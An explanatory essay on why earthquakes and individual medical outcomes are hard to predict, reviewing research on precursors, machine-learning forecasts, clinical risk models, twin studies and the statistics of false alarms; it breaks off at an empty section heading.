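One view is that large earthquakes start differently from small ones, with slow slip spreading over a patch of the fault and speeding up until the patch breaks. A larger patch would then lead to a larger earthquake. Bletery and Nocquet (2024) note in *Do large earthquakes start with a precursory phase of slow slip?* that laboratory experiments consistently show slip accelerating before a rupture, and that some suggest the amount of slip grows with the size of the earthquake. Olson and Allen made a related argument in *The deterministic nature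 of earthquake rupture* (2005). They examined 71 earthquakes and found that the frequencies in the first few seconds of shaking varied with the final magnitude, even when the rupture lasted much longer.

On the opposing view, large and small earthquakes start the same way, and a large one is one that keeps growing. Whether each patch of fault that breaks sets off the next depends on the stress there. Rydelek and Horiuchi (2006) looked for Olson and Allen's pattern in Japanese records and did not find it. Ide (2019) compared earthquakes off northern Japan and found many large ones whose first seismic waves were almost identical to those of small ones nearby. The Gutenberg–Richter law fits this view. With b = 1, one in ten of the earthquakes that reach magnitude 4 will also reach 5, and one in a thousand will reach 7, as if each had a fixed chance of growing by another unit of magnitude.

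Ide's finding is hard to reconcile with the idea that the first seconds of shaking determine an earthquake's final size. It is weaker evidence about slow slip beforehand, because slow slip produces hardly any seismic waves and two earthquakes could differ in it while their seismograms look the same. Even if Olson and Allen are right, their signal arrives only after the rupture has begun, so it could improve early-warning systems, which send alerts seconds before strong shaking arrives, but it couldn't predict an earthquake.

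### How rare false alarms must be

Large earthquakes are so rare that a seemingly excellent warning sign can still be wrong nearly every time. Suppose a fault has one large earthquake per century, and a sign appears in the week before 80% of them but also in 1% of ordinary weeks. A century has about 5,200 weeks, so there will be 52 false alarms for each earthquake. The chance that an alarm is right is

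0.8 / (0.8 + 52) ≈ 1.5%

This sign would still be informative, since it raises the chance of the earthquake that week about 80-fold, from 1 in 5,200 to 1 in 66. A forecaster could use it much as agencies use aftershock probabilities. But a city that evacuated for every alarm would do so about once every two years for a century, and the earthquake would still have a one-in-five chance of coming without an alarm.

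For alarms to be right half the time, the sign could appear in only 0.015% of ordinary weeks, or about once in 125 years. Nobody could confirm a rate that low from a few decades of records at one fault, so researchers would have to pool many faults and assume they all behave alike. They can't calculate the false-alarm rate by studying only the days before known earthquakes.

### Laboratory faults

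The best results come from laboratory faults a few centimetres across. For *Machine Learning Predicts Laboratory Earthquakes* (2017), researchers squeezed a plate between two steel blocks, with layers of glass beads to represent the crushed rock inside a fault, and pushed the plate down at a constant speed. The plate repeatedly stuck while stress built up, then slipped suddenly. According to Physics Today's *Predicting quakes in laboratory analogs*, the researchers recorded the sound of the grains, cut the recording into short windows, and gave statistics from each window to a random forest to forecast the time left until the next slip.

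The model reached an R² of 0.89. It used only the sound of the current moment, so it could not have succeeded by counting the seconds since the last slip. Some of the information came from a faint sound that researchers had dismissed as noise. The sound also revealed the friction and shear stress at that moment, which nobody can measure deep in the Earth.

Laboratory experiments also produce many repeated slips. If a plate slips every ten seconds, a four-hour recording contains 1,440 cycles. Recording that many cycles on a fault that ruptures every 150 years would take 216,000 years.

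Researchers have since moved to larger and more complex faults. Kyoto University's *Can AI help us predict earthquakes?* (2025) describes a model that predicts earthquakes on laboratory faults about a metre long. Its developers use the physics of the final stage of loading to explain the signals it relies on, and they regard it as a step towards short-term forecasts in nature. The model is an advance, but these faults are far smaller than the roughly 500 km of fault that ruptured in Türkiye in 2023.

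The natural faults most like the laboratory ones are those that slip often. In announcing the 2017 result, the University of Cambridge cited small repeating earthquakes on the San Andreas Fault and slow earthquakes, which last weeks or months, in Cascadia, off the Pacific coast of North America. In Cascadia, machine learning models can estimate from the continuous seismic signal how fast the plates are slipping past each other, and researchers have used these estimates to forecast the timing of slow earthquakes. Slow earthquakes return there roughly every 14 months, so two decades of records contain about 17 of them. Nobody has forecast the timing of a large, fast earthquake this way.

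More repeats would not remove every obstacle. A surface seismometer may be many kilometres from the fault, and the faintest sounds may not reach it. When researchers trained a model on catalogues of laboratory earthquakes instead of the full recording, its estimates of the fault's state got worse as the catalogues became less complete. Precursors may also last much longer on an uneven natural fault than in experiments, where Bletery and Nocquet put the accelerating slip at around a microsecond.

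### A GPS signal in the last two hours

Slow slip before a large earthquake should move the ground above it slightly, and GPS stations record ground movement. The movement would be far too small to detect at one station, so in a 2023 study in *Science*, Bletery and Nocquet combined 3,026 station records from the 48 hours before 90 earthquakes of magnitude 7 or more.

For each station they calculated g, the small movement that slow slip at the coming earthquake's starting point would cause there. They compared it with u(t), the movement that the station recorded, and added up the results:

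S(t) = Σ u(t) · g / σ²

The dot product is positive when a station moves in the expected direction, and dividing by the noise σ² gives quiet stations more weight. If faults did nothing unusual beforehand, S should fluctuate around zero. It did so for 46 hours, then rose for about the last two. The average over the last 110 minutes was 1.82 times the highest earlier 110-minute average. Of 100,000 sets of records from random times, 0.3% had a ratio this high, and 0.03% also had as steady a rise.

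Before the end of the month, Hubbard and Bradley offered an alternative explanation in their newsletter, *Earthquake Insights*. GPS stations in a region share errors, for instance from satellite orbits or the atmosphere, so they can all appear to drift the same way at once. If the drift happens to match the expected slip, every station adds to S. Such errors should cancel out over many earthquakes, but the three with the most weight supply 39% of the sum, and the signal weakens greatly without them.

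Owen (2023), in *Do earthquakes produce signals before they rupture?*, reports that the signal disappeared when Bradley and Hubbard removed the shared noise. Bletery and Nocquet later confirmed this. For the 31 earthquakes that had at least ten stations more than 200 km away, they averaged the records from those distant stations and subtracted the average from every record, and the rise vanished. When they used the average alone, the rise reappeared.

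They nevertheless defend the original interpretation. In one test they added an artificial slip signal to real noise recorded between 48 and 24 hours before each earthquake. Subtracting the shared noise erased the artificial signal too, so the correction can destroy a real signal. But the result depended heavily on which noise they used, and they acknowledge that the correction usually made the artificial signal easier to see.

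Bletery and Nocquet also found that the ratio was highest when they assumed slip at the true starting points of the earthquakes, and lower when they moved those points in steps of 50 km. In another test, they shuffled the expected movements g among the stations that recorded the same earthquake, which should make little difference if shared noise is the whole explanation. The shuffled data matched or beat the real ratio in 6.5% of cases. They count this as evidence against noise, but it wouldn't pass the usual 5% threshold, and the typical shuffled ratio was still 1.23. They accept that noise probably accounts for a significant part of the signal, and they withdrew an earlier suggestion that oscillations before the 2011 Tohoku earthquake were a precursor.

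New earthquakes have not settled the question. With 109 earthquakes and 5,015 station records, the ratio rose to 2.1, but the curve now dipped in the final minutes. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing precursory signals with kinematic GNSS*, applied the method to 24 stations around the magnitude 7.8 Kahramanmaraş earthquake of 2023 in Türkiye. They too found several hours of accelerating movement, but it disappeared when they processed the GPS data as one continuous record instead of joining separate daily files. The earthquake struck at 01:17 UTC, so a join at midnight would fall within the two hours before it. But only about one earthquake in twelve should strike in the two hours after midnight UTC, so the joins alone probably don't explain the rise in the combined data.

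The noise explanation looks more likely, mainly because the shared noise alone reproduces the signal. Even a real signal would be far from a prediction. It can't be seen before any single earthquake, and to look for it Bletery and Nocquet had to know where each earthquake would start and which way the fault would slip. If a future instrument could watch one fault for the same pattern, with the same 0.03% false-alarm rate for every two-hour period, it would give about 130 false alarms over the roughly 438,000 such periods in a century.

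### Clusters of small earthquakes before some large ones

Karimpouli and colleagues looked for warning signs in catalogues of small earthquakes. Their method sorts groups of earthquakes by similarity, and the researchers then check whether an unusual type appeared before the large earthquake. The method does not need examples labelled "before a large earthquake", of which there are far too few.

They began by linking each earthquake to the earlier one most likely to have triggered it, using a distance that combines time, space and magnitude:

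η = t · r^d · 10^(−bM)

t and r are the time and distance between the two earthquakes, d describes how the epicentres are spread across the map, and M is the magnitude of the earlier earthquake. A stronger earthquake counts as closer to those that follow it, so with b = 1, a magnitude 5 is a hundred times closer than a magnitude 3 at the same place and time. Earthquakes connected by chains of close links form a family. The researchers described each family by about 100 numbers, such as how tightly it was packed and how much strain it released. They then used k-means, an algorithm that divides cases into a chosen number of categories by assigning each case to the category with the nearest centre.

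They applied this to the years before five earthquakes:

| Earthquake | Magnitude | Unusual category beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Kahramanmaraş, Türkiye, 2023 | 7.8 | For about eight months |
| L'Aquila, Italy, 2009 | 6.1 | For about three months |
| Iquique, Chile, 2014 | 8.1 | For about two weeks |
| Amatrice, Italy, 2016 | 6.2 | None |
| Noto, Japan, 2024 | 7.5 | None |

In the first three cases, the unusual families were packed more tightly in space and time and released more strain than earlier ones. The Amatrice earthquake followed a long quiet period. At Noto, the events in the category that looked closest to failure were aftershocks of a magnitude 6.2 earthquake in 2023. Activity had returned to the least alarming category by the time the magnitude 7.5 earthquake struck. An observer who treated the tight clustering as a warning would have raised the alarm in 2023 and probably called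 it off before the larger earthquake.

Three successes out of five is not an ordinary success rate here, because Karimpouli and colleagues chose Kahramanmaraş, L'Aquila and Iquique on the grounds that earlier studies had already found unusual activity before those earthquakes. They also chose k-means partly because its categories fitted the known history at Kahramanmaraş, where three of the five algorithms they tried gave no sensible result. The datasets were also small, with 96 families at Kahramanmaraş and 44 at Iquique, each described by 99 features, though the categories stayed similar when the researchers used far fewer features.

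They then ran the method forwards in time. For Kahramanmaraş, they fitted the categories to 2017–2019 and checked, as each new family appeared, whether the data now needed another. The need for an extra category rose sharply from mid-2022, about when the unusual activity began. It also rose about a month before L'Aquila and two weeks before Iquique, but not before Amatrice or Noto.

This is a fairer test, but it still depends on hindsight, since the Kahramanmaraş catalogue covers a circle of 50 km around an epicentre that was unknown before the earthquake. The test also includes only about 130 ordinary weeks, from the start of 2020 to mid-2022, so a sign with a 1% weekly false-alarm rate would have a 27% chance of giving no false alarms. To estimate the rate, the researchers would need to run the method over many regions where no large earthquake followed. They say the method has potential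 for operational forecasting, but an expert still has to judge how worrying a new category is. In GFZ's *Hidden seismicity patterns before large earthquakes uncovered*, Karimpouli stresses that the method can't predict earthquakes deterministically.

A bolder claim came two years earlier in the UAF Geophysical Institute's *UAF scientist's method could give months' warning of major earthquakes*, which describes a machine-learning model that detected about three months of unusual small earthquakes over large areas before the 2018 Anchorage and 2019 Ridgecrest, California, earthquakes. Hubbard and Bradley reviewed a machine-learning paper from the same journal a month later and doubted that the model predicted anything. Two earthquakes are too few to show how often similar unrest occurs without a large earthquake following. Karimpouli and colleagues recall that decades ago another team's pattern-recognition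 algorithms also led, for a time, to claims of success.

### A field trial in China

*Earthquake forecasting using big data and artificial intelligence* (Saad and colleagues, 2023) reports a 30-week real-time test of a machine-learning model in China. Each week the model forecast whether an earthquake would strike in the following week, and where and how large it would be. According to the University of Texas at Austin, where part of the team worked, the model correctly forecast 14 earthquakes, missed one and gave eight false warnings. The university described this as 70% accuracy.

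The trial was prospective, which makes it better evidence than most claims in this field. But a forecast counted as correct if the earthquake fell within about 320 km of the stated place, and a circle of that radius covers more area than Italy. Earthquakes big enough to count were also common. If each week had one outcome, earthquakes struck in 15 of the 30 weeks, and the model correctly forecast seven quiet weeks. Someone who announced an earthquake every week, without having to give a location, would have been right half the time, compared with 14 of the model's 22 warnings.

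Warnings issued at random over the 30 weeks would do as well as the model's less than 2% of the time, so the model may have some skill at timing. But earthquakes cluster, and a model can do this well just by forecasting more of them after a busy week. Comparing it with ETAS, a standard statistical model of earthquake clustering, would show whether it had found anything more. The trial is also weak evidence about predicting large earthquakes, which are hundreds of times rarer.

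### Locations without dates

Researchers have had more success predicting where large earthquakes will happen. When two plates lock together, the ground above them slowly deforms, and GPS stations can measure this for years before a rupture. *New method predicts where massive earthquakes will strike*, a 2026 University of California, Riverside press release by Bernstein, describes a method that maps the locked parts of a fault. On the Kamchatka coast of Russia, the map matched the area that ruptured in a magnitude 8.8 earthquake in July 2025.

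Periollat and Funning (2025) had only 21 GPS velocities, so many different patterns of locking could fit the data, and they used a random search to find the range of patterns that do. Antipov (2026), in *ИИ выделила участок Камчатки, где будет мегаземлятресение*, reports that the researchers don't call their method artificial intelligence, though some headlines did. It is a mechanistic model of how a locked fault bends the ground, with its unknowns set from data. The plates at Kamchatka converge at about 80 mm a year, so a fully locked fault would have stored nearly 6 m of slip since its last giant earthquake, in 1952.

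The researchers used measurements from before the 2025 earthquake but published the study afterwards, so it was not a prospective test. Marking the sites of past giant earthquakes is also a strong baseline, and it would have picked out the same stretch of coast, which ruptured in 1952 and had been quiet since. A 2018 ranking based on past earthquakes did come out in advance. UC Davis' *Nowcasting and Kamchatka earthquake* reports that it gave Kamchatka a score of 70.4%, among the highest in the analysis. The eastern Aleutian Islands scored higher, at 77.8%, and their score has since risen to 81.4%. These scores help a government decide where to strengthen buildings first, but they don't give the date of an earthquake.

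The locations of aftershocks are easier to predict than those of large earthquakes, since the main earthquake has already happened and there are many examples. In *Deep learning of aftershock patterns following large earthquakes* (2018), DeVries and colleagues trained a network on more than 131,000 pairs of main earthquakes and aftershocks. The network used the stress changes that each main earthquake caused in the surrounding rock to forecast which blocks of rock would have aftershocks. It had six hidden layers of 50 units, with 13,451 parameters in total. It reached an AUROC of 0.85, compared with 0.58 for the standard stress formula.

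A year later, in *One neuron versus deep learning in aftershock prediction*, Mignan and Broccardo matched the network's score with a two-parameter logistic regression that used only the average slip and the distance from the rupture. Aftershocks mostly occur close to the fault that broke, and this is probably most of what the network learned. The network had beaten a weak baseline. A high AUROC is also easy to get here, since the map contains many distant blocks that any sensible model would rank low.

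### The official position

The US Geological Survey (USGS) says on its website that no scientist has ever predicted a major earthquake, and that it does not expect anyone to know how in the foreseeable future. USGS's *Can you predict earthquakes?* used nearly the same wording in 2004. The agency gives only probabilities for an area over a number of years. It adds that swarms, radon in well water and strange animal behaviour often occur with no earthquake afterwards, and that most earthquakes have no precursory events.

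The one well-known successful warning came in north-eastern China in February 1975. After a burst of small earthquakes and reports of odd animal behaviour, many people around Haicheng slept outdoors and survived the large earthquake that followed. In July 1976 an earthquake struck Tangshan, some 400 km away, without any such signs, and killed more than 240,000 people by the official count. The US Geological Survey puts its own effort into hazard maps and safer buildings.

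## How uncertain one patient's risk estimate is

Hospitals hold records of millions of heart attacks and cancers, so a machine learning model can train on far more cases than seismologists will ever get from any one fault. Forecasts for a single patient are still uncertain, and larger datasets remove only part of that uncertainty.

### What a clinical risk model outputs

A clinical risk model estimates the probability of a medical event from a patient's recorded features, such as age, blood pressure and test results. Doctors use such models to estimate the chance that a patient will develop heart disease within ten years or die after heart surgery, or that a suspicious tumour is cancerous.

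*The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals* (Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2025) defines a patient's risk as the probability of the event among people who have the same values for the model's inputs. It therefore describes a group and, unlike weight or blood type, isn't a fact about the individual patient. If a man's estimated risk of a heart attack is 12%, about 12 in every 100 men with his recorded features should have one. As with an earthquake forecast, a single outcome can't show whether the estimate was right.

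### The reference class problem

Every patient belongs to many groups at once, and the disease may be common in one and rare in another. The logician John Venn described this difficulty, the reference class problem, in 1866. In an invented example, 1,000 people of the same age have an average risk of 10%:

| | Active | Inactive | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smokers | 25 of 250 (10%) | 55 of 250 (22%) | 80 of 500 (16%) |
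| Non-smokers | 5 of 250 (2%) | 15 of 250 (6%) | 20 of 500 (4%) |
| All | 30 of 500 (6%) | 70 of 500 (14%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |

A model that uses only smoking gives a smoker who exercises a risk of 16%, while a model that uses only exercise gives the same person 6%. Both models are perfectly calibrated, but if doctors prescribe a drug when the risk is 12% or more, the patient gets it only under the first model.

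A model that uses both features gives 10%, which is a better guide because it uses more information. But a third feature, such as family history, would split the 250 active smokers again and change the estimate, and there is no natural place to stop adding features. With enough features no two people match, as with the children in the school-grades study, and the group contains only the patient, whose outcome has not happened yet. Long before that point, a model has to use data from people who are similar but not identical, and modellers disagree about who counts as similar.

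Some philosophers conclude that individual risks do not exist. Dekkers and Mulder (2020), in *When will individuals meet their personalized probabilities?*, question the assumption that such risks exist in the relevant sense and argue that perfect prediction for individuals will fail. *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* considers a doctor who thinks that a patient has a 10% chance of a stroke in the next five years. It argues that even if the 10% is treated as the doctor's degree of belief, the doctor still has to decide which facts should constrain that belief. It follows the philosopher Alan Hájek in holding that the reference class problem arises for every interpretation of probability.

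The problem is less severe for a model that doctors use on many patients, because outcomes can settle some of the disagreements. A researcher can take the people to whom one model gives a much higher risk than another and count how many fall ill. If the two models differ by 10 points on average over that group, at least one of them must be wrong by 5 points or more. The active smokers in the table are such a group. The models gave them 16% and 6%, and 10% fell ill, so both models were wrong about them and the researcher can correct both. With enough records, two models can't both fit the data while disagreeing widely about large numbers of people. The correction still doesn't show which 25 of the 250 active smokers will fall ill.

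### Chance and ignorance

Barreñada and colleagues separate the uncertainty that comes from chance from the uncertainty that comes from ignorance. Chance (statisticians say "aleatoric uncertainty") corresponds to the noise floor. Ignorance ("epistemic uncertainty") is a lack of knowledge about what the best possible model is. They divide it by its source:

- Estimation uncertainty comes from fitting the model to one particular sample of patients, and it shrinks as the sample grows.
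- Model uncertainty arises from the modeller's choices, such as regression or decision trees, which inputs to include, and how to treat a continuous measurement like age.
- Applicability uncertainty arises because hospitals define and measure things differently and treat different kinds of patient. One laboratory's test kit may read higher than another's. Doctors who label the training cases also disagree with each other, and sometimes with their own earlier readings, so Rosenthal and Sabuncu treat the expert as one more instrument with a measurement error.

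The usual confidence interval covers only estimation uncertainty, and most models don't provide even that. In *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models*, Riley, Collins and colleagues (2025) note that most give only a single figure for the risk, and argue that this should change.

### 59,400 models and the same hundred patients

Barreñada and colleagues studied how large each kind of uncertainty is when a model estimates the probability that a woman's ovarian tumour is malignant. This estimate helps doctors decide whether to refer her to a specialist cancer surgeon. The researchers had data on 1,122 women who had surgery at the University Hospitals Leuven, in Belgium, between 1999 and 2015, and set aside 100 of them as a fixed test group.

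The researchers' preferred model was a logistic regression with six inputs: age, tumour size, the share of the tumour that is solid tissue, a blood protein called CA125, whether there were tumours on both ovaries, and whether the scan found small growths with a blood supply. They then varied the method in ways that another competent team might have chosen. They tried 33 variations in the modelling, including random forests and a related tree-based method, XGBoost. They also tried 6 variations in the data, such as other ways of defining tumour size or of handling the CA125 tests, 31% of which were missing. The training patients came from Leuven, Rome or Malmö, which brought the total to 594 combinations. The researchers trained each combination on 100 different random samples of 400 patients, and did the same with samples of 2,000 and 10,000, making 59,400 models at each sample size.

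Every model then estimated the risk of the same 100 women. For each woman, the researchers took the range that holds the middle 95% of her estimates. They also calculated the share of models that differed from the majority on whether her risk was above 10%, a common threshold for treating a tumour as suspicious. This share can't exceed 50%.

| Training patients | One recipe: average range | One recipe: models in the minority | All recipes: average range | All recipes: models in the minority |
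|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.22 | 6% | 0.46 | 12% |
| 2,000 | 0.10 | 2% | 0.41 | 11% |
| 10,000 | 0.04 | 1% | 0.39 | 11% |

When all the models were built by the same method, using more patients made the risk estimates much less uncertain. With 400 patients, the estimates for an individual woman still ranged over 22 percentage points on average, even though a standard calculation puts the minimum sample for the preferred model at 359. With 10,000 patients, the range was only 4 points.

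When estimates from all the modelling methods were compared, adding patients to the sample barely narrowed the range of risks predicted for each person. With 10,000 patients, the range still averaged 39 percentage points, as wide as the gap between a 5% risk and a 44% risk. For one woman, it covered nearly the whole scale from 0 to 100%. A larger sample makes each method's estimates more stable, but it doesn't remove the differences between methods.

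The usual scores did not reveal this. Mean AUROC was 0.92 to 0.93 at every sample size, whether the researchers used one recipe or all of them, and average calibration hardly changed.

The 39-point figure probably overstates the uncertainty a careful team would face, because the 59,400 models were not equally good. Their AUROCs ranged from 0.83 to 0.98 at the largest sample size, some were badly calibrated, and some would have led to worse decisions than using no model. A hospital that tested these models on its own patients would discard many of them, which would presumably narrow the range. The researchers also generated the larger samples artificially, to match the statistical properties of the real patients, and repeated only the 400-patient analysis with real patients.

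Other features of the study have the opposite effect. Every recipe used the same six inputs, so the study left out the disagreements that come from choosing different ones. Barreñada and colleagues also point out that ovarian tumours are a favourable case, since few medical models reach an AUROC above 0.9. One reason is that the tumour is already benign or malignant on the day of the scan, and a pathologist can confirm which after surgery. Forecasting whether a healthy woman will develop cancer in the next ten years is usually harder, because the outcome also depends on things that have not happened yet. If the disease is rare, all the estimates will be low and their range narrower, but they can still fall on both sides of the treatment threshold.

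### Whether complex models do better than regression

The evidence on ordinary clinical data gives little reason to prefer a complex model. A 2019 systematic review by Christodoulou and colleagues, cited by Barreñada and colleagues, found that machine learning did not outperform logistic regression for clinical prediction. The review is old and doesn't settle the question for models with far richer inputs, such as those trained on national health records. In the ovarian study, the models built from decision trees had more estimation uncertainty than the regression models, and that uncertainty fell more slowly as patients were added.

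A neural network's risk estimate also depends on the seed, a number that determines the random starting values of the parameters and the random order of the training cases. Miller and Blume (2026), in *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare*, measured how much this matters for one patient. They trained regressions and neural networks 100 times each and compared the 100 versions' risk estimates for the same 10,000 test patients. They drew new training patients each time in one experiment, and kept the patients fixed and changed only the seed in another.

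On simulated patients, with 5,000 training cases, every type of model was right 74.0% to 74.1% of the time, including the simplest regression, with 6 parameters, and a network with 33,841. The networks' risk estimates for individual patients were much less stable. Changing the random seed alone moved them about as much as replacing the whole training set. A standard logistic regression has only one best solution for a given dataset, so it gives the same estimates every time. A large network has many solutions that are about equally good on average but give different risks for the same patient.

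The instability was greatest for simulated patients with middling risks, for whom the decision is often difficult. Miller and Blume found the same general pattern in data from GUSTO-I, a large heart attack trial, where the models forecast death within 30 days. They sensibly recommend choosing the more stable model when two are about equally accurate. A developer could also average the forecasts of many networks trained with different seeds, which would remove most of the variation due to the seed but not the variation due to the training sample.

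### Taking a model to another hospital

The ovarian study offers some encouraging evidence that models can work on patients from hospitals outside their training data. Two thirds of the recipes used training patients from Rome or Malmö, yet the mean AUROC on Leuven patients was still 0.93, so the models were generally good at ranking the women by risk.

A model's risk estimates can be wrong at a new clinic even if it ranks patients there as well as before. In the Leuven data, 37% of the tumours were malignant. Suppose a clinic with less selected patients, only 10% of whom have a malignant tumour, adopts a model that is well calibrated in Leuven, and that malignant tumours look the same in both places, as do benign ones. The odds of malignancy before the scan are 0.37/0.63 = 0.59 in Leuven and 0.10/0.90 = 0.11 at the clinic, so each patient's odds at the clinic should be about a fifth of the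 model's estimate. Among women at the clinic whom the model gives a 50% risk, about 16% would have a malignant tumour. Among those it gives 10%, the threshold for action, about 2% would. The AUROC would not reveal that every estimate is too high, because it depends only on the ranking.

The clinic can easily correct this error once it has recorded enough outcomes of its own. Differences in how scanners measure a tumour, or in which patients doctors refer, are harder to correct for. Barreñada and colleagues advise developers to build and test models at several centres and to keep checking and updating them locally. Rosenthal and Sabuncu add that testing on outside data reduces but doesn't eliminate the risk that a model has learned patterns specific to one dataset.

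A model built from clinical trial data may also fit poorly in ordinary care, or in a second trial with different criteria, because a trial admits only people who meet its criteria. Trial data are cleaner, though, because trials measure patients in a standard way.

### Why people with the same record differ

People with identical records can have different outcomes partly because of random mutation. Cancer develops when cells acquire mutations in certain genes, and chance plays a large part in which cells acquire them. *Enhanced DNA sequencing finds somatic mutations in twins*, a news report, describes a study of blood and cheek swabs from more than 1,000 twins aged 21 to 91. The researchers found over 340,000 mutations in the cheek tissue, more than 62,000 of them in genes related to cancer. Mutations in 46 genes gave cells a growth advantage. Smokers had more mutations in the gene NOTCH1,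 so some of the patterns were not purely due to chance. A swab might therefore let doctors measure some of what now looks like chance.

Medical records also leave out most of what people breathe, eat and catch, and contain little about the state of the body between appointments. A doctor cannot tell from a blood pressure reading whether a fatty deposit in an artery is about to break open. Treatment after the forecast can also change the outcome. If a doctor prescribes a drug because the predicted risk is high and the patient stays well, the forecast may still have been correct for an untreated patient.

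Identical twins have almost the same DNA. *Differences between germline genomes of monozygotic twins* (2021) found that such twins differ by an average of only 5.2 mutations from early development. They are also the same age and usually share a womb and a childhood home. If one twin has a disease, the other's chance of having it indicates how far their shared genes and circumstances determine it.

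If one identical twin has type 1 diabetes, the chance that the other also has it is well below one half. *Shared etiology of type 1 diabetes and Hashimoto’s thyroiditis*, a population-based study, included 17,995 pairs of identical twins. Both twins had type 1 diabetes in 21 pairs, and only one did in 74 pairs. Of the 116 affected people, 42 (36%) had an affected twin. Among non-identical twins, the share was 5%.

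A type 1 diabetes diagnosis in one identical twin raises the other's chance of having the disease from about 0.3% to 36%, more than a hundredfold. Even so, a forecast that the second twin will have it would be wrong nearly two times in three.

The effect is weaker for cancer. In the twin registers of Denmark, Finland, Norway and Sweden, the risk of prostate cancer by the age of 100 is 10.5% for men overall and 38% for those whose identical twin has had it. For breast cancer the figures are 9.4% and 28%.

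When only one of two identical twins has a disease, the difference may not be due to chance. One may have smoked or caught an infection that the other avoided, and the healthy twin may fall ill after the study ends. Such cases still limit how well a test of inherited DNA can predict disease, however thorough the test, because it would give both twins practically the same result.

The same reasoning applies to life span. Earlier twin studies estimated that genetic differences account for 20 to 25% of its variance, a share called its heritability. Shenhar, Pridham and colleagues (2026), in *Heritability of intrinsic human life span is about 50%*, argue that deaths from causes such as accidents and infections had obscured the effect of genes, and that heritability is about 50% when those deaths are excluded. If so, a perfect genetic forecast would have an R² of about 0.5. Its typical error would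 be √0.5, or about 71%, of the error from guessing the average life span for everyone. That would be a large advance on any current test, but most of the error would remain, and the forecast would be this accurate only in a hypothetical population where nobody died from such causes.

### A simulated infection with known equations

Real patients differ in so many ways that it is hard to isolate the effect of any one difference. Mai, Wang and colleagues (2015), in *Outcome prediction in mathematical models of immune response to infection*, avoided this by simulating patients with a mechanistic model. The model's equations track the amount of the infecting microbe, active white blood cells, tissue damage, and cortisol, a hormone that restrains the immune response. Each simulated patient recovers, dies with the infection still active, or dies from inflammation after the body has cleared the microbe.

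The equations contain no randomness. They have 21 parameters, such as how fast the microbe grows, and each simulated patient is one set of values for them. Mai and colleagues drew the values at random around typical ones and controlled how much the patients differed by changing the spread. In one example, they gave 20 patients the same starting levels of all four quantities. If the patients had been identical, all would have died of inflammation. With a 10% spread in the parameters, 11 died of inflammation, 4 died with the infection active and 5 recovered.

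The researchers then trained a logistic regression on 800 patients to predict the final state from the four starting levels, and tested it on 9,200 others. When all the patients had the same parameters, it was almost always right. As the patients became more varied, its accuracy fell and levelled off near one third, the accuracy of guessing among three equally likely outcomes. For simpler versions of the equations with two possible outcomes, accuracy mostly levelled off near one half.

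A more flexible model could hardly have done better than the regression. For each of 1,000 starting states, Mai and colleagues simulated 100 different patients and recorded how often the most common outcome occurred. The average of these frequencies is the highest accuracy any model could reach from the starting levels alone, and the regression came close to it. Adding measurement error made the forecasts even less accurate.

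Mai and colleagues call the result a fundamental limit on prediction, but like other such limits it holds only for a given set of measurements. In these simulations, a patient's 21 parameters and four starting levels determine the outcome completely, so anyone who knew them all could use the equations to predict it without error. The apparent randomness in the regression comes from not knowing the parameters. But doctors can't measure most such quantities in a living patient, so the limit remains in practice even when the equations are known.

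With a 5% spread in the parameters, accuracy rose towards 100% as the researchers took the four measurements later in the infection, when patients heading for different outcomes already differed more. But the doctor then learns the prognosis later, when there may be less time to act on it.

### What an AUROC of 0.75 means for the people flagged

An AUROC of 0.75 sounds respectable for a forecast of future disease. Hingorani, Gratton and colleagues (2023), in *Performance of polygenic risk scores in screening, prediction, and risk stratification*, use a method that converts such a score into the numbers a patient would care about. It assumes that scores follow two bell curves with the same standard deviation, one for people who will get the disease and one for people who won't. The distance between the centres of the curves is then

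d = √2 × Φ⁻¹(AUROC)

where Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a number of standard deviations. For an AUROC of 0.75, d is 0.95. If doctors accept a false-positive rate of 5%, meaning that they flag 5% of the people who will stay healthy, the cut-off lies 1.645 standard deviations above the healthy centre. That is 0.69 above the centre for future patients, and about 24% of them score higher.

Suppose that 5% of 10,000 people will get the disease.

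- Of the 500 who will get it, the model flags 122 and misses 378.
- Of the 9,500 who won't, it flags 475.

Of the 597 people who receive a warning, 122 (about 20%) get the disease, and the rest are false alarms. The people warned have four times the average risk, which may well justify an inexpensive precaution, but three quarters of future patients get no warning. Lowering the cut-off until the model flags 20% of the people who stay healthy would catch 54% of future patients, but only about 13% of those flagged would get the disease.

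*Assessment of the value of polygenic risk scores* calls a test that detects 15% of cases at a 5% false-positive rate poor, and one that detects 80% good. By the same formula, detecting 80% requires an AUROC of about 0.96. Polygenic risk scores add up the effects of many small genetic differences. Hingorani and colleagues examined 926 of these scores for 310 diseases and found that the median score detected 11% of future patients at the same false-positive rate, and 12% for coronary heart disease. Among 50-year-olds with an average ten-year risk of 5%, about one in nine of the people flagged would develop the disease.

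The ovarian model is much more useful to an individual woman, partly because its AUROC is higher and partly because malignant tumours are common among the women scanned. With an AUROC of 0.93 and 37% of tumours malignant, the same calculation gives a detection rate of 67%, and 89% of the women flagged would have cancer.

### Better care on average

Barreñada and colleagues argue that a risk model is still worth using if it improves decisions across a population, for instance by being cost-effective, even when its estimate for any one patient is unreliable.

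Using data from UK Biobank, a large British health study, Hingorani and colleagues estimate that 7,997 out of 100,000 people would have a heart attack, a stroke or a similar event within ten years. A model using conventional risk factors puts 26,722 people above a 10% risk, and 4,783 of the events would occur in that group. Giving everyone in the group a statin, a cholesterol-lowering drug assumed to cut the risk by 20%, would prevent 957 events. Giving the same number of prescriptions to people chosen at random would prevent about 427, less than half as many.

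Out of every 100 people above the threshold, about 18 would have an event without the drug. The drug prevents 3 or 4 of those events, but nobody can tell whose events it prevented, even afterwards. People below the threshold, who don't get the drug, have 40% of all events.

Average benefit is a convincing reason to use a model, provided the model is calibrated for the population in question. It is a weaker reason to choose any particular model, because two models with the same average benefit may pick out different people. The statin figures also come from a calculation, not a trial. They assume that everyone takes the drug as prescribed and that it reduces everyone's risk by the same proportion, which can't be checked with a risk model. Barreñada and colleagues conclude that doctors should discuss the uncertainty with patients and treat the estimate as one input to a shared decision.

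More information about each patient can improve average results, but often only slightly. In the UK Biobank analysis, adding polygenic scores to the conventional risk factors raised the number of events prevented from 957 to 974, with 277 fewer people on statins. That is one more event prevented for every 5,882 people who have the genetic test.

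## Forecasting illness and life events from large records

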